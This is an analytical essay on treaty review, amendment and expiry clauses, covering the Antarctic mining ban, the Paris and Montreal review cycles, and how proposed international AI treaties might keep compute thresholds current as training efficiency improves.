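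### Article XII and the way out

Under Article XII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), the consultative parties can amend the treaty at any time if they all agree to the change and ratify it. Since June 1991, any one of them has also been able to demand a conference of all the parties to review how the treaty is working. This makes a review much easier to start than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where a majority has to ask for one.

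A majority of the parties at the conference can approve an amendment, if that majority includes a majority of the consultative parties. If all 58 parties attended, 30 votes would be enough, provided at least 15 came from consultative parties. But the amendment would enter into force only when all 29 consultative parties had ratified it.

If the amendment has not entered into force within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. Even a state that voted against the amendment or refused to ratify it could leave. The treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause, so a party can choose to leave under its terms only after an amendment fails in this way.

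The South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2025) suggested that the United States could propose changes at an annual meeting or a review conference and, if they were approved but not ratified, leave within two years. Leaving would take at least four years, because the United States could give its two years' notice only after waiting two years for ratification. Only an amendment approved at a review conference allows this kind of withdrawal, so the United States would first have to persuade a majority of the other parties.

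### From regulated mining to a ban

The 1959 treaty does not mention mining. By 1969 companies were asking governments about prospecting in Antarctica, and the oil price rise of 1973 increased their interest. The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, explains why this interest worried the consultative parties. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. Article IV of the treaty sets the dispute aside by leaving existing claims as they were and prohibiting new ones. A government could have revived the dispute by issuing a mining permit.

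The consultative parties called for voluntary restraint on mining in 1977 and decided in 1981 to negotiate rules for it. In June 1988 they concluded a minerals convention, which assumed that some mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* reports that in May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign and wanted a ban instead. France joined the initiative that August. Because the convention could enter into force only if all seven claimants joined, Australia's refusal alone was enough to stop it. A handbook note on the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) records that no state has ratified it.

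At their regular meeting in October 1989, the consultative parties agreed to hold a special meeting on environmental protection. It began in Chile in November 1990 and continued in Madrid the following year. By June 1991 most of the text was ready, but delegates could not agree on how a later conference might change the mining ban. The British minister Tristan Garel-Jones told Parliament that the United States had asked for more time to consider this (Hansard (1991)). Other governments offered a compromise. President George H. W. Bush accepted it on 3 July because it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations", according to a statement held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991).

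When the parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection on 4 October 1991, they had gone from planning for mining to prohibiting it in just over three years, without amending the 1959 treaty or calling a review conference. The Protocol entered into force in January 1998.

The review date may still have influenced the talks. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a minerals agreement before 1991 would show that the consultative parties could deal with problems as they arose. In 1991, negotiators hoped to finish by the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in June, partly to prevent a review. They missed that date by more than three months, but nobody called a review. Instead, 40 parties meeting in Bonn that October issued a formal declaration of support for the treaty, as *Antarctic nations reaffirm Treaty after 30 years* (1991) reports.

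### What changes in 2048

The Protocol's own review clause is Article 25. Until 2048, the parties can amend the Protocol only if all the consultative parties agree to the change and ratify it. After that, any consultative party can demand a review conference, whose rules would differ from those for a review conference on the 1959 treaty.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest review conference | June 1991 | January 2048 |
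| Votes to approve an amendment | A majority of the parties present, including a majority of consultative parties | A majority of the parties, including three quarters of those that were consultative parties in 1991 |
| Ratifications needed | All consultative parties | Three quarters of consultative parties, including all those of 1991 |
| Exit if the amendment is not in force | After two years, with two years' notice | After three years, with two years' notice |

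The rules for amending the Protocol relax less in 2048 than they appear to. From then on, 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 could approve an amendment over the objections of the other six, if a majority of all the parties agreed. But any of those six could then block it by refusing to ratify. With today's membership, only the three states that became consultative parties after 1991 would lose their veto.

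Article 25 also keeps the mining ban in place until a binding legal regime for mining is in force. That regime must include an agreed way of deciding whether to allow any project and on what terms, and it must safeguard the positions on territorial claims that Article IV protects. A proposal to change the ban at a review conference has to include such a regime. Governments would therefore have to negotiate something like the 1988 convention, which took them six years.

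The Protocol's mining ban is most vulnerable to states withdrawing. If a conference approved an amendment in 2048 and some states did not ratify it, the first withdrawals could take effect in 2053. A state that withdrew would no longer be bound by the ban, but it would still be a party to the 1959 treaty, which provides for inspections and freezes territorial claims. No single government could trigger this right to withdraw, because a conference would first have to approve an amendment.

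### The belief that the ban expires

The mining ban has no end date. The Australian Antarctic Program calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception and traces it to the Protocol's review provisions. Newspapers described the ban this way in 1991, and Garel-Jones had told Parliament that Britain had proposed a "moratorium", which usually means a temporary halt. A review will not take place automatically in 2048, because a consultative party has to request one.

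The consultative parties have tried to correct the mistaken belief that the ban expires in 2048. In Helsinki in 2023, all of them, including Russia and China, adopted a resolution reaffirming the ban. Daily Maverick (2024) quotes an American embassy statement that the ban "does not expire in 2048 or any other year" and that three quarters of the consultative parties had co-sponsored the proposal.

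Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* agrees that the mining ban has no expiry date but complains that the ban's defenders play down the possibility of a review. The complaint is fair, because from 2048 opponents of the ban will no longer need unanimity to get an amendment approved, and a failed amendment could let them leave the Protocol.

### Why nobody has called a review

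No consultative party appears to have seriously considered using Article XII since 1991, so there is no record of a government weighing a review and deciding against it. Explanations of why the clause has gone unused have to rest on the treaty's rules and on how governments have behaved in other negotiations.

One explanation for why the review clauses have gone unused is that the regular meetings already serve the purpose of a review. The Office of Technology Assessment made this argument in 1989. By then the consultative parties had agreed on nearly 150 recommendations, on subjects from tourism to telecommunications, and had negotiated separate conventions on seals and marine life. According to an introduction to the *Final Report of the Eleventh Antarctic Treaty Special Consultative Meeting* (1991), the Protocol drew largely on recommendations from earlier meetings.

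Most of this evidence comes from before 1991, when governments could not yet call a review. Hemmings (2010) argues in *After the Party* that the Antarctic system entered "institutional stasis" once the Protocol was complete, though a charitable view is that governments needed the next two decades to put it into practice. Since completing the Protocol, the parties have created a permanent secretariat and, in 2005, adopted rules on liability for environmental emergencies, which have still not entered into force. The success of the regular meetings therefore explains the lack of a review in the early 1990s better than the lack of one since.

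The amendment rules are a stronger explanation. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the 1991 date was very significant, because amending the treaty would be as difficult at a review conference as at any other time. This is true of ratification, where every consultative party keeps its veto, but the argument does not account for the right to withdraw that a failed amendment creates. A government that wants to change the treaty gains little from a conference if it cannot persuade the others to ratify. But high thresholds do not explain why nobody has called a conference just to air a grievance, which a consultative party can do without winning any votes.

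Governments may also fear that a conference would reopen the question of territorial claims. The Office of Technology Assessment considered these claims the greatest potential threat to the system and described Article IV as the glue that held the treaty together. When the consultative parties decided to negotiate on minerals in 1981, they agreed in advance to leave Article IV alone, and they protected it again in the Protocol. These decisions show how carefully they avoid the subject, but not that fear of reopening it has stopped anyone from calling a review. A conference could not change Article IV against a claimant's wishes. The greater danger is that an amendment would fail and some states would leave, freeing themselves from the treaty's limits on claims.

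A review conference would also give a vote to all the parties, including the half that cannot take decisions at ordinary meetings. The consultative parties, which take those decisions, have little reason to call a conference where their own majority would no longer be enough to carry a decision. They have long protected their control, and they resisted any wider negotiation after Malaysia brought Antarctica to the UN General Assembly in 1983 and called for a new international agreement.

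Finally, few governments or companies have had a strong enough interest in mining to challenge the ban. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* (2026), by William Muntean of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel to make extraction worthwhile. The highest price ever was about $150, in 2008. Ice covers more than 98% of the land, and the continent has no commercial ports or airports. These obstacles explain the lack of pressure on the mining ban, but not why governments with other complaints have left Article XII unused.

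### Pressure on the ban and deadlock over new protection

Russia has raised the most suspicion about mining. In February 2020 a Russian firm announced it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential hydrocarbon resources in the Southern Ocean. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) reports that six surveys suggest deep interest in the Weddell Sea, part of the area that Argentina, Chile and Britain all claim, but adds that surveys do not prove a reserve exists. According to CSIS, neither Russia nor any other country active in the region has taken any step towards commercial extraction.

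Muntean expects mining to remain unlikely for decades but recommends a permanent ban to discourage governments and companies further. A 1990 US law already makes it illegal to carry out or finance mining in Antarctica. Congress could repeal that law before 2048, but the Protocol would still bind the United States.

The annual meetings have struggled to agree on new protection. *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, observes that the 2023 meeting's climate change declaration contained no binding obligations. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a campaign group, reports in *The Antarctic Treaty* that disagreements have held up several proposals, including some for new protected areas. The parties have made more progress on openness. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*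 that they published the minutes of their 2026 Hiroshima meeting less than a month after it ended, following a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

The deadlock is worse in the separate commission that manages fishing around Antarctica, which also decides by consensus. Its members ended their October 2026 meeting in Hobart without agreeing on new marine reserves or revised rules for catching krill (Heilprin (2026), *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). It was the tenth year in a row without a new protected area, and the failed proposals included protection for the western Antarctic Peninsula (Heath (2026), *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*).

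ASOC is somewhat reassured by these disputes, because governments that cannot agree on a new reserve are unlikely to agree to lift the mining ban. A review conference would not help supporters of stronger protection break the deadlock. They might win a majority for an amendment to the 1959 treaty, but a single consultative party could refuse to ratify it, and after two years that party could give notice and leave.

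## Scheduled stocktakes in the climate and ozone treaties

The parties to the Antarctic Treaty review it only if a government asks them to. Two treaties outside the field of security, the Paris Agreement of 2015 on climate change and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, require their parties to assess progress every few years so that they can tighten their commitments soon afterwards. Each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol can set a stricter limit that binds them all.

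### How the Paris cycle works

Every five years, each party submits a pledge, officially called a nationally determined contribution, setting out how far it intends to cut its emissions. The treaty obliges governments to submit pledges and to adopt policies aimed at meeting them, but not to meet them. An earlier climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, had set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada left when it was about to miss its target.

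Under the ratchet, each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* says a new pledge "must" represent a progression, but the treaty uses the softer word "will", and nobody has the authority to reject a pledge that falls short.

The global stocktake comes two years before new pledges are due. Article 14, reproduced in Peeters (2021), *The Global Stocktake*, requires the parties to assess their "collective progress" every five years, starting in 2023, unless they decide otherwise. The assessment is collective, so it does not grade individual countries. A diagram from the UN climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2016) shows that governments must then take the results into account when they prepare their pledges.

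Governments are meant to submit their pledges nine to twelve months before that year's climate conference, so that the secretariat can add them up in time. A committee can ask a late government to explain itself, but the treaty requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". There is no penalty for late, weak or broken pledges.

### The first stocktake and the pledges that followed

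The parties completed the first stocktake in Dubai in December 2023. They called for tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also asked governments to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024. Only 13 countries had updated those targets by September 2025, and together they produce less than 1% of global emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*.

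The next pledges, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025.

| Date | Parties that had submitted new pledges |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 or 15 of 195 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 countries that had submitted pledges by the day of the deadline, while IISD counted 15. The countries that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions. The United States submitted its pledge on time but left the Paris Agreement less than a year after the deadline.

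The annual conference in Brazil, which opened on 10 November 2025, seems to have been a more effective deadline than the official one. In the six weeks before it, 49 parties submitted pledges, although 28 of those were the European Union and its members, which submit a single joint pledge.

Among the parties that submitted the first 64 new pledges, 89% had targets for their whole economy, up from 81% in their previous pledges, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). But the pledges fell far short of the cut of about 60% that scientists say is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. In November 2025, UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) projected that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below their 2019 level. A year later, with many more pledges in, the projected cut was 6%, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut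 emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). By then the secretariat had stopped counting the United States and had fewer missing pledges to estimate.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its own projections every year. The table shows the warming UNEP expects by 2100, drawn from the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), which summarises UNEP's findings, and ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

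| UNEP report | If governments keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

UNEP's projection of warming fell by about 0.3°C in 2025. Changes in UNEP's methods accounted for 0.1°C, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves only about 0.1°C from the new round of pledges. By 2026, the withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions had returned the projection to the lower end of the 2024 range.

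### How much credit the cycle deserves

Supporters of the agreement prefer to judge it over a longer period. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, stated that the agreement "is working" because expected warming had fallen to about 2.6°C, from more than 4°C in some projections made before 2015. The secretariat similarly contrasts the 12% cut in emissions it projected in 2025 with an earlier projected rise of 20 to 48%.

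These comparisons overstate the agreement's effect. The secretariat took its projected rise from three scenarios that assumed little or no climate policy, and governments would surely have adopted some policies anyway. Solar and wind power have also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, as UNEP notes in a summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Well before 2015, Germany and China had begun subsidising solar panels, which helped make them cheap.

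Actual emissions have changed less than the projections. They grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since then. The later period includes the pandemic, and slower growth in China also helped. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and the agreement probably encouraged some of those policies. Governments have to produce a plan every five years, and campaigners and courts can use it against them. But most of the improvement since 2015 came before the first stocktake, so the stocktake cannot have caused it. The secretariat's 2026 review of the pledges found "positive uptake" of the stocktake's results, according to an earlier Antalya draft, but a government can mention a recommendation in its pledge without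 planning to emit less because of it. The stocktake and the pledges after it probably lowered projected warming by 0.1°C at most, and the departure of one large emitter was enough to undo that.

The cycle has run only once in full, and the second round has started badly. Ministers launched the second stocktake in Antalya on 18 November 2026 (Roychowdhury 2026, *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*). Four days later the conference ended without adopting its main decision, because the parties could not agree whether to mention the move away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, relying partly on unnamed sources from developing countries. The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what pledges should contain. They did agree on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31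 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

Governments also disagree about when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which writes the main scientific reports they use, should publish the next ones. In October 2026 the panel's members failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)). Under all four options listed in Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), only the report on physical science would be ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. The reports on the effects of warming and on how to cut emissions would come later. Some governments want all three in 2028 so that the stocktake can use them, while others object to rushing the scientists.

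### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol limits how much of these and similar chemicals each country may make and use.

Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties must reassess the limits at least every four years. At least a year before each reassessment, they convene panels of experts on the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the available technology and its costs. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can tell governments whether a substitute is ready.

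The parties can then adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. A government proposes a change at least six months before the annual meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. In practice, they have adopted adjustments by consensus. The change binds every party six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them, without new ratification. A government can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

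Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used one in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone.

### CFC-11 from freeze to phase-out

CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, was among the first chemicals covered. The table shows the limits on consumption in developed countries, relative to 1986 levels.

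| Decision | Limits |
|---|---|
| Original treaty, 1987 | Freeze from 1989; 20% cut from 1993; 50% cut from 1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995; 85% cut from 1997; phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994; phase-out by 1996 |

In five years, the parties turned a planned 50% cut into a complete phase-out, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010. The London adjustment took effect in about eight months. An amendment adopted at the same meeting to add other chemicals took more than two years to enter into force.

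Here too, the review cycle was only one of the causes. Scientists had established by 1988 that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, promised that year to stop making them. Governments would probably have acted in any case. But the adjustment procedure let them change the law within months in response to new science and new substitutes. In 2007, after the first alarm had passed, they used it to bring forward by ten years the phase-out of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs.

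The phase-out of CFC-11 later suffered a setback. In 2018 American government scientists reported from air samples that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although governments had declared almost no production since 2010. Factories had been violating the phase-out without reporting what they made. Other researchers traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen by 2019.

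### Who decides, what binds and what happens to laggards

| | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Each government, for itself | All the parties together |
| What is legally binding | Submitting pledges and reporting on them | The limits themselves |
| What happens to laggards | Questions from a committee | Help first, then warnings and possible loss of treaty rights |

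Russia's case shows how the Montreal Protocol handles states that fall behind. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 phase-out. They restricted its exports of CFCs and made foreign funding for its factories depend on its progress, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. A separate fund pays developing countries for the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The parties also do not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gives states a reason to join.

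In *Rational design in motion*, the political scientist Alexander Thompson (2010) applies rational design theory to the climate negotiations before Paris. He distinguishes flexibility that changes the rules for everyone from flexibility that lets some states depart from them. States need the first kind when they all face the same uncertainty, and the second when the uncertainty affects some of them more than others. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol change the rules for everyone. The Paris Agreement goes further than the second kind, because it sets no common limit on national emissions for states to depart from.

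Thompson also found that uncertainty explained the flexibility of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 but not the later changes, which owed more to self-interest and bargaining power. Self-interest and bargaining power probably shaped the Paris Agreement too. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be affordable, whereas every economy depends on fossil fuels. The states with most to lose would not have let a two-thirds majority set their limits, so the Paris Agreement might have had far fewer members if its drafters had copied the Montreal Protocol.

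### What could carry over to a weapons treaty

One weapons treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, already allows adjustment without ratification, and its members used this in 2019 to list novichoks. But that decision only extended a duty to declare chemicals, whereas the ozone parties used adjustments to deepen the required cuts. Nuclear-armed states would be very unlikely to let others deepen cuts to their arsenals this way. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would protect the nuclear powers as a group but not individually, since three of the five could outvote the other two.

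A collective stocktake makes sense for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Weapons cannot be added up in this way. If one country scraps 500 warheads while its rival builds 200, the total falls, but the first country may feel less safe. A stocktake of weapons would have to assess each state separately, which the Paris parties chose to avoid.

Cheating is also more dangerous under a weapons treaty. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, because the damage builds up slowly and the factories stopped. A state that secretly built even a few nuclear weapons could change the balance with its neighbours before anyone could respond. Five years between assessments would be far too long for detecting violations, so a weapons treaty would need continuous inspections alongside any stocktake.

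States also keep secret much of the information needed to assess a security treaty. By November 2026, 140 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their first reports on emissions and progress, and outsiders can check the figures against fuel statistics and satellite data. The nuclear powers have not agreed even to private questioning about their arsenals at NPT conferences. Inspectors can work with confidential data, as they did under New START, but an independent panel of experts could not publish a full assessment using such data. There is usually no equivalent of air sampling either, though large nuclear explosions leave seismic and radioactive traces.

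Voluntary pledges have worked between rivals at least once. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts within days. They could act quickly because they had no text to negotiate, but neither side had a right to verify the other's cuts. An automatic ratchet, in which each pledge must be stricter than the last, would be harder to sustain. A state will not promise to keep disarming regardless of what its rivals do, and it has a reason to make its first pledge weak if it expects later ones to be stricter.

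The Montreal Protocol's order of steps would be easier to copy. Experts report first, and governments decide soon afterwards, knowing in advance what kind of decision they may take. NPT reviews have no independent technical assessment to start from. Governments are negotiating a science body for the Biological Weapons Convention that would provide such assessments for that treaty, but under the current proposals, governments would still need consensus to act on its reports.

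## Review and expiry clauses for an AI treaty

A treaty on advanced AI would need adjustments at least as quick as the Montreal Protocol's, because the technology changes much faster. Most drafts researchers have proposed rely on a training-compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which starts to go out of date as soon as it is set.

### Three drafts

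The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than developers used for some well-known models in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and requires monitoring of all large clusters of AI chips.

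Finke starts from the same kind of limit but gives it a five-year term. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty instead. Developers could train models above the threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judged the risk acceptable.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Scholefield and colleagues |
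|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two | Not specified |
| Scheduled review | Every three years | At the end of the term | None |
| Who changes the limits | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The parties, after a new organisation proposes conditions | AI safety institutes |
| Emergency powers | Immediate changes lasting up to 30 days | None | A pause for any model the institutes judge too risky |
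| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | Four months | Not specified |

A review conference is less necessary for the conditional treaty than for the other two, because the institutes would revise the threshold themselves and judge each large model as developers built it. But the treaty depends on every major power trusting those institutes, and China had no single official institute in early 2025.

### Changing the limits of a permanent treaty

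Under MIRI's draft treaty, all parties could attend the review conferences held every three years, but only an Executive Council could amend the treaty. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and an amendment would take effect for everyone once both agreed. This would be much faster than waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify. However, the conference could do little except give advice, and other governments may hesitate to join a treaty that two states can amend without their consent.

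Scher and colleagues chose a review every three years, rather than every five as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may have to be shorter still. They cite the NPT's review conferences as an example of adapting a treaty without amending it, but the example looks less convincing after three failed conferences in a row.

The clauses that operate between conferences are more important. A technical body would propose changes to definitions and thresholds, and either Council member could veto them. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director-general could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which chip clusters are monitored or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

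The emergency power is therefore a small sunset clause inside a permanent treaty, and the old rule returns by default. If the director-general lowered the threshold after a worrying discovery, either government could restore the higher one by withholding its approval for a month. Blocking an ordinary change seems to require a veto, which is harder to do quietly. Letting emergency changes stand until a Council member objected would remove this difference, but it would give the director-general a great deal of power.

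Leaving would be much harder than under any of the weapons treaties. A government would have to cite extraordinary events and give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it had left, the other parties could take "protective actions" against it, including military strikes as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

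Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which is shorter than about 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. Finke considers a case where a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading members and begins building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to complete, so a four-month notice period should let members leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

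Finke's notice period lets members leave a treaty that outsiders are undermining, while MIRI's gives the remaining members time to make sure that a departing state cannot build anything dangerous.

### A five-year term and how Finke rates it

In Finke's plan, the parties would set up a new organisation at the start of the five years to propose relaxation conditions, under which the limit on training could rise. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

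Finke judges each way of relaxing or ending the limits by four criteria: accuracy (whether the limits are relaxed only when the danger has fallen), verifiability (whether everyone can tell if the condition has been met), how much sovereignty governments keep, and whether earlier treaties provide a precedent.

| Basis for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
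|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed time limit does worst on accuracy and best on verifiability and precedent. Finke still recommends one, because nobody can yet say precisely what progress would make it safe to continue, and a date can serve as a placeholder until somebody can.

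That is a reasonable use of a date, but the plan does not specify what happens if the two extra years also pass without agreement. Presumably the limits would end, even if the parties had disagreed because some thought the danger was growing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely. This would help only if the group left out the governments most likely to refuse, and a treaty could hardly exclude the United States or China from it.

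### Proposals for much shorter intervals

Other researchers want to revisit thresholds far more often. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and that Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the expiry date into AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that enforced the agreed rules, and each version of the rules would last for perhaps three months. A small group of major states would have to sign the next version, or the chips would lock down.

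This reverses the usual effect of a sunset clause. When New START lapsed, both sides were free to exceed its limits. Under this proposal, everyone's chips would switch off if governments failed to agree, so every government would have a reason to reach agreement. But any government could also demand concessions by threatening to withhold its agreement, especially a government that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version when there is no agreement on a new one, though they admit that in a group of three, two members could still combine against the third.

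The processors could not enforce everything, because a country with its own chip factories could make chips without them. Governments would still have to agree on which chips need a processor and how many unprotected chips anyone may connect. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate these thresholds continuously.

### How fast a limit goes stale

A simple calculation shows why the proposed intervals are so short. If some quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then over a review interval of *T* years it grows by *g*ᵀ. To keep the growth between reviews below a factor *k*, the interval can be no longer than

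*T* = log *k* / log *g*

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 16-fold in three years.

Training methods improve as well. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that the recent trend looks much faster. The third quantity is task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its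 later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are closer to four months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Over three years | Over five years | Longest interval that keeps growth below double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 16 | 98 | 9 months |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3 | 27 | 243 | 7½ months |
| Task length, long-run trend | 3.3 | 35 | 380 | 7 months |
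| Task length, recent trend | 8 | 512 | About 33,000 | 4 months |

These rates should not be multiplied together, since models can complete longer tasks partly because of more chips and better methods. They also affect different parts of a treaty. Growth in chip sales gives inspectors more to watch, while growth in task length would make obsolete any clause that defined dangerous AI by what current models can do.

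Better training methods weaken a FLOP threshold. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained three years from now with 10²⁴ FLOP would be about as capable as one trained today with 2.7 × 10²⁵. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the first review conference. After about four years and two months, a developer could train a model with just under 10²² FLOP, which MIRI's draft allows without approval, and still match the capability of models the draft originally banned.

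The limit on chips would weaken in the same way. MIRI's draft leaves clusters unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of progress at the same rate, it could produce an equally capable model in about 81 days. Keeping the original protection would mean cutting the cluster limit to a third of its level every year. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to that of a home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, before Finke's treaty would end.

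Thresholds also become outdated before a treaty enters into force. MIRI imagined a gap of one or two years between proposing its thresholds and putting them into effect, during which training efficiency would improve by a factor of three to nine.

Not everyone would lower the threshold in response. Aarne and Petrie note that better methods usually help the largest developers too, so the most powerful models will probably still come from whoever has the most chips. They conclude that an agreement can follow the frontier as it moves instead of defending a fixed level of capability. A regulator with that aim might raise the threshold over time to avoid spending effort on models that have become ordinary. The parties therefore need to agree on what the threshold is for, because the same technical report could lead one government to propose raising it and another lowering it.

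### How a working treaty would change these rates

All these growth rates come from a world without a treaty, and MIRI's draft is designed to slow them. It would monitor or close the factories that make AI chips, and it would restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list. MIRI notes that restricting research also makes FLOP a better guide to capability, because models then differ mainly in how much computation went into them.

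The formula also shows how well the restrictions would have to work. Drift would stay below a factor of two only if growth were no more than about 26% a year for a three-year review, or 15% for a five-year term. Compared with a threefold yearly improvement, the research restrictions would have to slow progress by about four fifths in the first case and seven eighths in the second. That would be hard to achieve with rules that inspectors would check mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI's three-year interval is defensible if the research ban works, but much too long otherwise.

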